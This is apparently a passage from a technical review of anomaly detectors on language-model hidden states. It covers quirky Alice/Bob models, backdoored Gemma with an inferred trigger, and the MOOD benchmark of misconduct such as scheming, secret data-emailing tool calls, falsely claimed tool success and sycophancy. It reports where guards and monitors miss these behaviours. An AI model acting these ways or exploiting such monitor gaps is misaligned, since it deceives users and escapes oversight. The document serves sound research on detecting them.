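The contrast between models may depend partly on which tokens were sampled. Massive activations often occur at the first token, where Raman and colleagues found values of about −300 in Llama-3.1-8B, far larger in magnitude than the 30 to 40 in this study. Llama's software normally adds a special token before the text, so the first word is not the first token. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally start with the text itself, so a noun or verb that opens a sentence can have a massive activation. If that explains the collapse, it might not affect a detector that uses only the last token of long prompts, even in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

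### Keeping 90% of the variance

In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 90% rule keeps only one component, leaving 1,535 of the 1,536 directions in the residual. The score is then almost the same as straight-line distance from the mean with the dominant coordinate removed. Variation raises the score even in the remaining directions where normal inputs vary most, as if they should hardly vary there.

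Those directions contain nearly everything the model represents about the text. Li and Subramani trained linear classifiers to identify a word's grammatical form, such as its tense or number, from its hidden state. Using hidden states from halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, the classifiers were 93.1% accurate on German words. The German data had nine grammatical categories, which a linear classifier could hardly separate using one component.

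To see the effect on detection, suppose a simplified version of this layer has one direction with a variance of 1.86 million because of a massive activation, 100 directions with a variance of 14 each, and 1,435 with a variance of 0.1 each. An anomaly shifts the vector by 5, or about 16 standard deviations, along one of the 0.1-variance directions. The developer sets the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and values along the directions left in the residual are Gaussian.

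With the massive activation in the fitting set, the 90% rule gives k = 1. Normal inputs then have an average r² of about 1,544, with a standard deviation of 198, and nearly all of that variation comes from the 100 directions with a variance of 14. The anomaly adds only 25 to r², so the detector catches about 1.3% of such anomalies, barely more than the false positive rate.

If the developer excludes the dominant coordinate first, the same rule gives k = 100. The average r² falls to 143.5 and its standard deviation to 5.4. An addition of 25 is now about 4.6 standard deviations, so the detector catches about 98% of the anomalies. Mahalanobis distance would catch about 97% with or without the dominant coordinate if the covariance is known.

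In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the rule gives k = 2,051. Storing that many components takes 8.4 million numbers, about as many as the distinct entries of the full covariance matrix, and finding them requires more than 2,051 samples. If a developer had only 200 prompts, the rule would give a k below 200, because 200 samples vary in at most 199 directions.

If PCA keeps 2,051 of the 4,096 components, the residual covers the other 2,045 directions. If these are Gaussian with equal variances, the residual detector catches about 22% of anomalies that shift the vector by ten standard deviations along one of them, compared with 11% for Mahalanobis distance over all 4,096 directions. The residual detector does better on these shifts because fewer directions add noise to its score, but it catches only 1% of shifts along a kept direction.

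Excluding tokens with massive activations or standardising each coordinate before PCA would prevent one coordinate from determining k. Neither step identifies the best k, and reconstruction error on normal inputs alone can't identify it either, because adding a component never increases the residual r, even on held-out inputs. The residual is therefore always smallest when every component is kept, and then every input scores zero.

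### Anomalies in kept directions and noise in the rest

Keeping a fixed number of components, k, means guessing which directions will separate anomalies from normal data. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments, images of house numbers differed from CIFAR-10 mainly in the components after the ninth, so a residual with k = 9 could detect them. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, CIFAR-10 images differed from CIFAR-100 in the 120 directions of greatest variance and looked normal in the others, so a residual with k = 120 would miss them. A second score on the kept components, like the Gaussians of Ndiour and colleagues, covers the directions that the residual ignores.

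Even a good choice of k can leave too much noise in the residual, because the leftover directions rarely have equal variances. Suppose 500 of the 2,045 leftover directions in the Llama example have a variance of 1 and the other 1,545 have a variance of 0.01. A shift of 20 standard deviations along one of the low-variance directions has a length of only 2, so it adds 4 to r². On normal inputs, r² has a standard deviation of about 32, so the detector catches hardly more than 1% of these anomalies at a 1% false positive rate.

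Dividing each squared displacement by its variance would let the detector catch nearly all of these anomalies, but only if the fitting set is large enough to estimate the small variances accurately.

### Curved data and kernel PCA

If normal inputs lie on a curved surface, a flat subspace either cuts through the surface or contains all of it. In the earlier example of normal points around a circle, now with radius 1, keeping k = 1 component gives normal residuals from 0 to 1, and an anomaly at the centre has a residual of 0. With k = 2, every point has a residual of 0.

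Kernel PCA maps each vector to new coordinates in which the data lie closer to a flat subspace, then applies PCA. In this example, adding the squared distance from the origin as a third coordinate turns (x_1, x_2) into (x_1, x_2, x_1² + x_2²). The third coordinate is 1 for every normal point, so two components hold all the variance. The residual is |x_1² + x_2² − 1|, which is 0 on the circle and 1 at its centre.

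*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tests two mappings on vectors from image classifiers. The simpler one divides each vector by its length. The second does the same, then passes the normalised vector u through several thousand functions cos(ω · u + b), where ω and b are random. For two normalised vectors u and v, the inner product of the mapped vectors approximates a Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), which is close to 1 when u and v are near each other and close to 0 when they are far apart. After either mapping, the method applies ordinary PCA and computes the usual residual.

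On ImageNet, dividing by length gave an average AUROC of 0.839, and adding the random cosines raised it to 0.875. The plain residual scored 0.574 in the comparison by Shen and colleagues, so most of the improvement came from the division. The Gaussian kernel without the division did very badly. The version with both the division and the random cosines still missed 48.6% of anomalies at a threshold that passed 95% of normal photographs. Fang and colleagues chose the kernels by hand and tuned their settings carefully, which is harder for a developer who has no example anomalies.

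In an extended version of the paper, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue that dividing by length helps because it improves centring. Anomalies in their image data had different lengths from normal inputs, so the mean of the normal inputs was a poor centre for them. This explanation is incomplete, because a difference in means would normally make anomalies easier to detect. A simpler explanation is that r grows with the length of the vector if the mean contributes little to the leftover directions. Anomalies with short vectors then get small residuals, much as Müller and Hein's detector missed every anomaly whose vector they had halved.

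### High variance and the model's output

PCA ranks directions by variance, but a high-variance direction need not affect the model's output. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) gives an example from a ResNet50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. Adding the same constant to every class score leaves the softmax unchanged, so moving a vector along the direction that adds such a constant has no effect on the output. This direction lined up most closely with the first principal component, so a PCA residual would exclude most of it.

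Zöngür and colleagues split the vector according to the classifier's weights instead. A singular value decomposition of the weight matrix orders directions by how strongly they affect the class scores, and the detector uses those with the least effect. They reason that training mostly shapes the influential directions to fit the known classes, so the others retain more information about unfamiliar inputs. They scored each photograph by its cosine similarity to the most similar training images within the chosen directions. The table compares ways of choosing the directions.

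| Directions used for the cosine | AUROC, obvious anomalies | AUROC, similar anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 0.878 | 0.718 |
| Left over after PCA keeps 95% of the variance | 0.716 | 0.641 |
| The same, with the softmax-invariant direction added | 0.906 | 0.657 |
| Least effect on the class scores | 0.927 | 0.675 |

Adding one direction back to the PCA residual raised AUROC from 0.716 to 0.906 on obvious anomalies. For anomalies similar to the normal photographs, using all directions worked better than using any of the subsets. These scores measure angles within the residual, so they don't show how much detection based on the residual's length would improve.

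The method would need changes for a language model. The model scores tens of thousands of tokens or more, usually far more than the number of coordinates in the hidden state, so there is generally no direction that leaves every token's score unchanged. Some directions may still have very little effect on the scores, but the output matrix acts only on the final hidden state, after normalisation. At a middle layer, the effect of a direction also depends on all the layers that follow.

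### Learning a second subspace from outliers

Shen and colleagues' method learns one set of components for normal images and another for outliers used as example anomalies, and fine-tunes the network so that each group fits its own subspace and not the other's. The anomaly score is the squared residual in the normal subspace minus the squared residual in the outlier subspace. A relatively small k worked best.

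The average AUROC rose to 0.987 on CIFAR-10 and 0.911 on ImageNet. Much of this increase depended on changing the network. With the network frozen and only the two subspaces trained, AUROC on ImageNet was 0.882, almost the same as the 0.881 of the length-normalised Mahalanobis distance, which uses no outliers. Compared with that distance, the full method was better on anomalies that resembled normal photographs (0.885 against 0.815) and slightly worse on obvious ones (0.936 against 0.948).

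Like the relative Mahalanobis distance, this score assumes that anomalies will resemble the comparison data, which is hard to ensure for unforeseen misconduct.

### Evidence from language models

There is little evidence for PCA residuals on language models. All the detection results above come from images, and Li and Subramani measured the shape of hidden states without testing a detector. The closest evidence comes from Podolskiy and colleagues' work on intent classifiers, where unfamiliar requests stood out in the components beyond the number of intents. Their score still divided by the variances, however, which a PCA residual does not do. The result makes the number of classes a natural value for k in a fine-tuned classifier.

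A general-purpose model has no list of classes to guide the choice of k. Researchers have also tried replacing the flat subspace with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a hidden state from a small number of learned features. A developer who already computes Mahalanobis distance from an unshrunk covariance can test the PCA residual with little extra work, because the same displacements z_i give r for every value of k.

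## Detecting a switch to faulty reasoning in quirky language models

Most of the anomalies so far were unusual inputs, such as unfamiliar requests or photographs. But a model can also process an ordinary input in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag such cases, whatever the cause. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates this with a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to replace it with a convincing fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason, and a detector should flag the difference.

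By this standard, a strange input, such as a harmless conversation in Swahili, is not an anomaly if the model processes it normally. ARC hoped to find a formal explanation of a model's normal outputs and then test whether that explanation held for each new input, but had no adequate definition of such an explanation. Johnston and colleagues tested a simpler hypothesis, that unusual processing produces hidden states that are statistical outliers.

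### Alice's answers and Bob's rules

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) developed the setup in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. The table gives the rules for six tasks.

| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
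|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Is it the true sum with the first digit raised by one? |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of 2,000 positive words? |
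| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second sentence contain a negation? |
| SciQ (science questions) | Is this answer correct? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying passage? |

Bob's faulty rules often give the right answer. For example, he says a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero. So he gets Berlin right but London wrong, because London's longitude is just below zero. A detector should flag both answers, because the model used the faulty rule for both.

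Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task. They replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names, and the models learned which kind of answer to give for each name. The researchers fitted the detectors on the easiest quarter of questions, with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with the other 12 names of each kind. Prompts with Bob-like names counted as anomalies.

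The split by difficulty imitates a problem in supervising capable models. People can check a model's answers to easy questions and use them as trusted examples, but they can't check the answers that most need monitoring.

### Arithmetic and other tasks

Johnston and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues proposed in 2000. LOF compares how densely fitting points surround x with how densely they surround its neighbours. Take the k fitting points nearest to x. The reach distance from x to one of these neighbours, o, is the larger of two numbers: the distance between x and o, and the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The local density ρ(x) is 1 divided by the average reach distance from x to its neighbours. Then

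LOF(x) = (average of ρ(o) over the neighbours o) / ρ(x).

LOF is about 1 for a point in an evenly filled region and larger for an isolated one. In the earlier example with two tight groups around (8, 0) and (12, 0), a new point at (10, 0) had a Mahalanobis distance of zero. If normal points are typically 0.1 from their nearest neighbours, the new point is about 20 times as far from its nearest neighbours, so its LOF is about 20.

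On Mistral, the average AUROC over all tasks was 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.846 for LOF. On Llama, the averages were 0.741 and 0.762, respectively. Results were sharply divided by task. The table gives the AUROC for each task after combining the scores from all layers. The Mahalanobis results for Mistral come from an earlier research update by EleutherAI, the group behind both studies of quirky models.

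| Task | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, LOF | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | not reported | not reported | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.491 | 0.581 |
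| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.846 | 0.517 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.658 | 0.541 | 0.488 |
| Inference | 0.568 | 0.513 | 0.532 | 0.558 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.619 | 0.365 | 0.572 |

Both scores detected Bob-like prompts almost perfectly in arithmetic. On the other tasks, their performance ranged from near chance to perfect for Mistral and was close to chance or worse for Llama.

Some of the failures on Llama occurred because the model did not learn to switch rules on the hard questions about hemispheres, inference and science, so there was no anomalous behaviour to detect. Without these three tasks, Llama's average is 0.857 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.843 for LOF, which reverses their order. The order on Mistral is also uncertain, because EleutherAI's earlier update gives an average of 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance, above the 0.846 for LOF. The experiments therefore don't show that either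 score is better.

The failures on population and sentiment are more serious, because Llama did learn Bob's rules for these tasks. In a later update, EleutherAI reports that Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks and leaned towards the correct answer even with Bob-like names. Longer training would probably not have changed this, since the researchers had already trained each model until its validation loss began to rise. EleutherAI still considers Llama's behaviour on the tasks it learned clearly quirky, and concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

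### Detecting the name instead of the reasoning

Mallen and colleagues' original detector had seemed much more successful. They trained a probe at every layer to predict the answers to Alice's easy questions, then computed Mahalanobis distance on the probes' outputs (one number per layer). The detector's AUROC averaged up to 0.95 over 11 tasks.

However, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice". The new names prevent this because none of the names in the test set appear in the fitting set. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar name would have an AUROC of 0.5.

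Johnston and colleagues measured how varying the names affected detection with Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's hidden states. Detection was worse or no better on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many tasks. EleutherAI's earlier update reports a similar decline for the probe-based method. At least part of the original success therefore came from recognising a name.

Even varied names leave a less obvious cue. The model has to distinguish Alice-like names from Bob-like ones before it can choose a rule, so its hidden states could encode the kind of name whether or not it goes on to reason differently. The result for modular addition on Mistral suggests that this happens. Johnston and colleagues list this task among those on which the model failed to learn quirky behaviour. It answered the two groups of prompts in much the same way, yet the detector separated them with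 an AUROC of 1.000.

They also calculated AUROC separately for questions on which Alice and Bob agree and those on which they disagree. For Mahalanobis distance, it was 0.828 and 0.790 on Mistral, and 0.750 and 0.712 on Llama. Detection was slightly better when Bob's rule happened to give the right answer. This is encouraging for mechanistic anomaly detection, which is supposed to flag right answers reached in the wrong way, but one would expect the same result from a detector that responds to the kind of name.

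### Why changing the score changed little

Tasks that were easy for one detector were usually easy for the others. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of LOF. It correlated at 0.99 with that of a simple detector that counts the sparse-autoencoder features active on a new prompt but never active in the fitting set. This count had an average AUROC of 0.737 on Llama, compared with 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance.

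Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on hidden states draw the same distinctions. The correlations don't quite show this, because they compare AUROCs and not the scores of individual prompts. Two detectors that both succeed on arithmetic and fail elsewhere will have highly correlated AUROCs even if they miss different prompts. Still, no alternative that used only the fitting set made detection work on the difficult tasks.

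One of these alternatives was a normalising flow, a trained function that transforms hidden states so that they follow a simple distribution. In principle, it can model distributions that a Gaussian can't. Scoring Llama's hidden states by the flow's density gave an average AUROC of 0.581. Mahalanobis distance on the transformed states gave 0.737, and its results on each task were close to those on the original states. This was not a fair test of a more flexible density, because the researchers had trained the flow on the original Llama. EleutherAI suggests that fine-tuning or the style of the prompts had moved the hidden states away from the distribution the flow had learned.

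Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the leading principal components improved detection on some tasks and worsened it on others. On Mistral, it raised the AUROC from 0.687 to 0.760 on sentiment and from 0.568 to 0.673 on inference, but lowered it from 0.988 to 0.754 on hemispheres. As with PCA residuals, the best choice of components depends on the directions in which anomalies differ from normal data.

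### The distance between the two groups

The distance between the average Alice-like and Bob-like hidden states predicted detection well. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr Σ,

where μ_A and μ_B are the means of the two groups in the test set and tr Σ is the total variance of all the test vectors. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower values than Mistral.

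A calculation gives almost the same limits. Suppose the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, both groups are Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the detector uses the exact mean and covariance of the Alice-like group. The total variance is then about 4,096, so if S is 0.01, the squared distance between the means is about 41, which adds 41 to the average D² of Bob-like prompts. The standard deviation of D² on normal prompts is 90.5, more than twice this increase, so the AUROC is about 0.63. If S is 0.1, the average D² rises by about 420, and the AUROC is 0.999.

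In this example, the Gaussian already describes the normal hidden states perfectly, so switching to another method, such as LOF or a normalising flow, could improve detection only by luck. This may be why such different scores gave such similar results.

But the groups can be separable even when S is low. Here the means are 6.4 standard deviations apart, enough for a probe to separate the groups almost perfectly, but nothing in the fitting set identifies the direction between them. If the hidden states were identical, even a probe would fail.

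S can also be low when Mahalanobis distance works well, because S is divided by the total variance instead of the variance in the relevant direction. Suppose one of the 4,096 directions has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the groups differ by 2 along it. S is only about 0.001, but the difference is 20 standard deviations and the AUROC is again about 0.999. This may explain the three exceptions EleutherAI found, all in particular layers of Mistral, where detection was fairly good despite a low S.

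Results from a score called quantum entropy suggest that on some tasks the information was present but hard to find. The score uses the whole unlabelled test set as well as the fitting set. It rescales the hidden states so that the fitting set has equal variance in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test set varies most. It combines the distance along that direction with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. In the example above, with S at 0.01 and equal numbers of Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, the test set would have a variance of about 11 along the line between the two means and 1 in every other direction.

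On Mistral, quantum entropy raised the average AUROC to 0.936. It outperformed Mahalanobis distance on both sentiment (0.975 vs. 0.687) and inference (0.814 vs. 0.568). On Llama, it reached 0.789 on sentiment but only 0.538 on population, where the two groups may be much harder to distinguish.

This method would be hard to use for monitoring rare misconduct. It works best when the test set contains many anomalies of the same kind, as it did here. If only one prompt in 10,000 were Bob-like, the extra variance in the example would fall from about 10 to 0.004, far too little to detect. The method also can't catch the first anomaly as it happens, because it needs a collection of them.

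### When correct answers look anomalous

Splitting the questions by difficulty unintentionally linked difficulty to the correct answer in two tasks. In the population task, easy questions were about large cities and hard questions were about small cities. The correct answer was therefore "yes" for every easy Alice-like question and "no" for every Alice-like question in the test set. In SciQ, more than 99% of correct answers were "true" in the fitting set, and more than 99% were "false" in the test set.

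This can make the anomalies look more normal than the normal inputs. When Alice and Bob disagree on a hard SciQ question, the correct answer is nearly always "false", so Bob's answer is "true", like the answers in the fitting set. On these questions, the AUROC on Mistral was 0.419 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.296 for LOF and 0.195 for Mahalanobis distance on the leading principal components. With the last two scores, Bob's wrong answers usually looked less anomalous than Alice's correct ones.

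The shift was just as extreme in the population task, but Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.000 on Mistral. When EleutherAI plotted the hidden states from layer 16, Alice-like and Bob-like prompts separated along the first principal component, and easy and hard prompts separated along the second. A change in the correct answers therefore harms detection less if the model represents the anomaly strongly in another direction.

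A developer who can trust only easy examples may face the same problem. Comparing how often the model gives each answer in the fitting set and in deployment would reveal such a shift without requiring labels.

### Signals from outside the hidden states

Changing what the detector measured had a larger effect than changing the score. Johnston and colleagues also used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for one answer over the other would change if an attention head's output were replaced by its average. The detector looks for unusual patterns in these estimates, one per head. Its results correlated at only 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance on hidden states.

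On Mistral's inference task, LOF had an AUROC of 0.957 with these estimated effects, compared with 0.513 with hidden states. On the sentiment task, however, using the effects lowered the AUROC from 0.658 to 0.432. Simply combining the two kinds of data did not improve the average, so a developer without labelled anomalies would not know which kind of data to use on a new task.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the model's loss instead of its hidden states. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts a given output. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the model's own output for the new input. If the model processes the new input in the same way as the trusted ones, their losses should rise and fall together, so a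 low average correlation indicates an anomaly.

The new method was tested on backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. When a fixed tag in the prompt triggered the backdoor, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 and the new method 1.000. In a harder test, the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.554, and dividing the vectors by their length raised it only to 0.581. The new method still reached 0.982. TED, a method that uses the arrangement of neighbouring hidden states, reached 0.761. The choice of score can therefore matter even when the data are hidden states.

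This fits the results with varied names, since Mahalanobis distance again did much worse without a fixed word to detect. However, the backdoored model always responded with the same hostile sentence, which it did not give to normal prompts. Keenan and colleagues' score depends on the model's output, so it may partly reflect that sentence. Quirky models are a stricter test in this respect, because Alice and Bob choose from the same two answers. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separated the two characters' prompts in these models.

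Johnston and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to real misconduct. Their tasks and triggers were simple and artificial, they tested only two models, and performance varied so much between tasks that it could be no better than chance on a new one. They consider these methods weak detectors that may be useful where the stakes are low. EleutherAI lowered the work's priority after the results on Llama.

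Keenan and colleagues' method requires much more computation than a hidden-state score, which usually needs only one pass through the model. They therefore suggest running a hidden-state detector with a low threshold first, then using their method to check the inputs it flags. This would work well for the fixed tag. For the software-engineer trigger, a hidden-state detector with an AUROC of 0.554 would have to flag most normal inputs to catch most of the anomalies, so running it first would save little computation.

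## Flagging unforeseen misconduct in the MOOD benchmark

Each of the quirky models had a single faulty rule, but misconduct in a deployed assistant is likely to be more varied. The assistant might lie about a failed task, flatter a user or write unsafe code, and its developer may not have foreseen all of these. Feng and colleagues built MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark of such failures, and used it to test whether Mahalanobis distance helps a guard model catch kinds of misconduct missing from its training.

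### Seven kinds of misconduct left out of training

Existing guard models are poor subjects for such a test because their developers have trained them on vast collections of known failures, so it is hard to find one that is new to them. Any new failure that researchers did find would probably be in the next generation's training data, and the benchmark would soon be out of date.

Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards and deliberately left some known kinds of misconduct out of the training data. They took prompts from a public dataset, had a language model answer them with a specified degree of harmful intent, and had a second model score how harmful each answer was. This gave them 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The test sets contain seven other kinds of misconduct.

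| Kind | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised by, for example, a simple cipher | 583 |
| Missing tools | Claims success after a function call fails, or calls a function that does not exist | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly makes an extra call, such as emailing the user's data to someone | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security flaw | 1,998 |
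| Scheming | Plans to harm the user in a visible scratchpad, while avoiding detection | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Showers the user with praise and endorses whatever they believe | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions | 1,499 |

In the first four sets, the prompts differ from those in training. The other three use familiar kinds of prompts, so only the response is unusual.

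The underlying language models' pretraining data may have described such behaviour. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mostly in later training. They also had a language model search the guards' training set for each kind of misconduct. For six of the seven kinds, it flagged at most 2.9% of conversations, mostly by mistake according to Feng and colleagues. It flagged 7.8% for controlling responses, so this kind may have been more familiar to the guards than the others.

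### Adding the distance to the guard's score

The guard reads the last token's final-layer hidden state and outputs a number g, which is higher for conversations it classifies as unsafe. The detector fits a single Gaussian to the same hidden states, using only the safe training conversations, and computes the Mahalanobis distance D. The combined score is

S = g + λD,

where λ is a weight. Feng and colleagues used the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceeded it, which means that adding the distance does not increase false alarms on familiar conversations. None of the seven unfamiliar sets influenced λ or the threshold.

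A weighted sum doesn't quite meet Feng and colleagues' stated aim of flagging any conversation that looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, because the distance needed to flag a conversation depends on the guard's score. Suppose λ is 0.1, the threshold is 6 and a typical distance is 60. If g is −1, which is close to undecided, a distance above 70 is enough to flag the conversation. If g is −6, which strongly indicates that the conversation is safe, the distance has to exceed 120. The distance therefore helps most when the guard's score only weakly indicates that a conversation is safe.

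A developer could instead give the guard and the detector separate thresholds, each with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and flag a conversation if either score exceeds its threshold. A large enough distance would then always flag the conversation. But the stricter threshold lowers the guard's own average recall from 38.8% to 33.7%, and the detector would have to make up the difference.

### Results for Gemma 2 9B

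The table gives recall for guards based on Google's Gemma 2 9B at a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations. The last column adds perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations.

| Kind | Guard alone | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
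| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages overstate recall on unforeseen misconduct because they include the familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth set. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds of misconduct alone, the guard caught 31.3%. Adding the distance raised this to 38.1%, and adding perplexity as well raised it to 39.2%.

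Jailbreaks and scheming account for about 61% of the improvement from the distance. Many of the jailbreaks contain encoded text, and the scheming conversations contain a scratchpad. MOOD has no harmless conversations with ciphers or scratchpads, so it can't show whether the detector responded to the misconduct or to these formats.

Perplexity helped with sycophancy but not with function calls. Feng and colleagues explain that a sycophantic reply contains many surprising words of praise, whereas a deceptive function call may contain only a few unusual tokens. Averaging perplexity over the whole conversation hides those few tokens.

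The size of the gain is uncertain. For the guard with the distance, an additional analysis in the paper gives 43.1% instead of 44.8%, and the leaderboard of MOOD Bench, the benchmark's public version, gives 46.7%. The leaderboard figure is higher almost entirely because recall on missing tools is 17.4% there instead of 2.7%. Adding perplexity to the distance also lowers the leaderboard average slightly, to 46.5%.

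The gain also depends strongly on the false positive rate. The distance raised the published average from 33.7% to 34.9% at a rate of 0.5%, and from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%. These figures suggest that the distance could be of little use to a busy service, which may need a rate far below 1%. However, the threshold for 0.5% depends on only about 11 of the 2,160 safe conversations.

Mahalanobis distance improved the published average for all six models that Feng and colleagues tested, by 2.6 to 7.6 points. A guard based on Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 34.1% with the distance alone and 36.7% with both the distance and perplexity, slightly more than the 36.0% that a guard with 32 billion parameters averaged on its own.

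### The safe–unsafe axis

To understand why the distance helped more on some sets, Feng and colleagues applied PCA to the hidden states of the guard based on Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, which they call the safe–unsafe axis. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay along it, while those with function calls or insecure code lay far from it. The distance increased recall most, in relative terms, on the sets furthest from the axis.

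In absolute terms, though, recall rose least on these sets. It went from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code, from 0.6% to 3.6% on missing tools and from 0.0% to 0.4% on hidden tool calls, compared with gains of more than 6 points on both sycophantic and controlling conversations. Any increase from zero is infinite in relative terms, even if the detector still misses nearly every case.

Conversations can therefore look very unusual in a plot of the leading components and still go undetected. The guard may assign them such a high probability of being safe that the distance does not outweigh g. Ordinary variation in other directions may also dilute the signal from the leading components.

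Training a guard can also erase distinctions that a detector needs. The guard computes g as a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, so its training loss depends on the hidden state only through that sum. Training separates safe conversations from unsafe ones along one direction, but the loss does not require separating a harmless recipe from a harmless Python function. If these two and insecure code all end up with nearly the same vector, no score computed from that vector can tell them apart. *Position*, a paper on the limits of supervised classifiers as anomaly detectors, makes a similar argument using a cat-and-dog classifier, which may confidently misclassify an aeroplane.

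Feng and colleagues suggest that this loss of distinctions explains why many of the test conversations lie so close to the training data. It probably doesn't fully explain the missed function calls and insecure code. Computing the distance on the original Gemma model, before guard training, should avoid the loss. But with the original model's last token, recall was 0.6% on missing tools, 1.8% on hidden tool calls and 0.0% on insecure code, no better than the guard alone. This comparison is inconclusive because the procedure for choosing λ may have given the original model's distance very little weight.

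Guard training can thus improve detection by Mahalanobis distance overall while removing information about some anomalies. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz) reports that fine-tuning can also substantially change the performance of Mahalanobis distance in image models.

### Distances of 50 to 100

Feng and colleagues explain that they could not simply add the Mahalanobis distance to the guard's output because the distance is much larger, typically 50 to 100. This range can also be used to roughly check the Gaussian assumption. Gemma 2 9B's hidden states have 3,584 coordinates, so a typical distance should be about √3,584 ≈ 60. If the hidden states were Gaussian and the covariance known, 98% of normal inputs would have distances between 58.2 and 61.5.

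Without shrinkage, the average D² over the fitting set is close to the number of coordinates for any data, so the fact that the reported range includes 60 is not evidence about the shape of the distribution.

The width of the range is more informative. Distances of 50 and 100 give D² values of 2,500 and 10,000, or 0.7 and 2.8 times the expected 3,584. If all these distances came from familiar safe conversations and a single model, the hidden states would be far from Gaussian. A random scale shared by all the coordinates, as in the earlier model of heavy tails, could produce such a spread. Errors in the estimated covariance are a less likely cause, because with tens of thousands of conversations to fit it on, they would raise the distances of new inputs by only a few percent.

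However, Feng and colleagues don't say which model or conversations the range describes. The square root of the hidden size varies from 39 to 72 across their six models, and unusual conversations would extend the range further. A histogram of D for familiar safe conversations from one model would settle the question.

### Training on more kinds of misconduct

A developer could broaden the guard's training instead of adding a detector. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a new guard for each of the seven kinds, with the other six added to the original training set. The table shows each guard's recall on the kind left out of its training, again for Gemma 2 9B.

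| Kind left out | Original guard | Original guard with distance | Guard trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
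| Average | 31.3% | 38.1% | 51.8% |

Broader training raised the average by 20.5 points, about three times as much as the Mahalanobis distance did. But some of the kinds of misconduct are similar, so a guard trained on hidden tool calls has an advantage in detecting missing tools. Truly unforeseen misconduct may not resemble anything in the training set.

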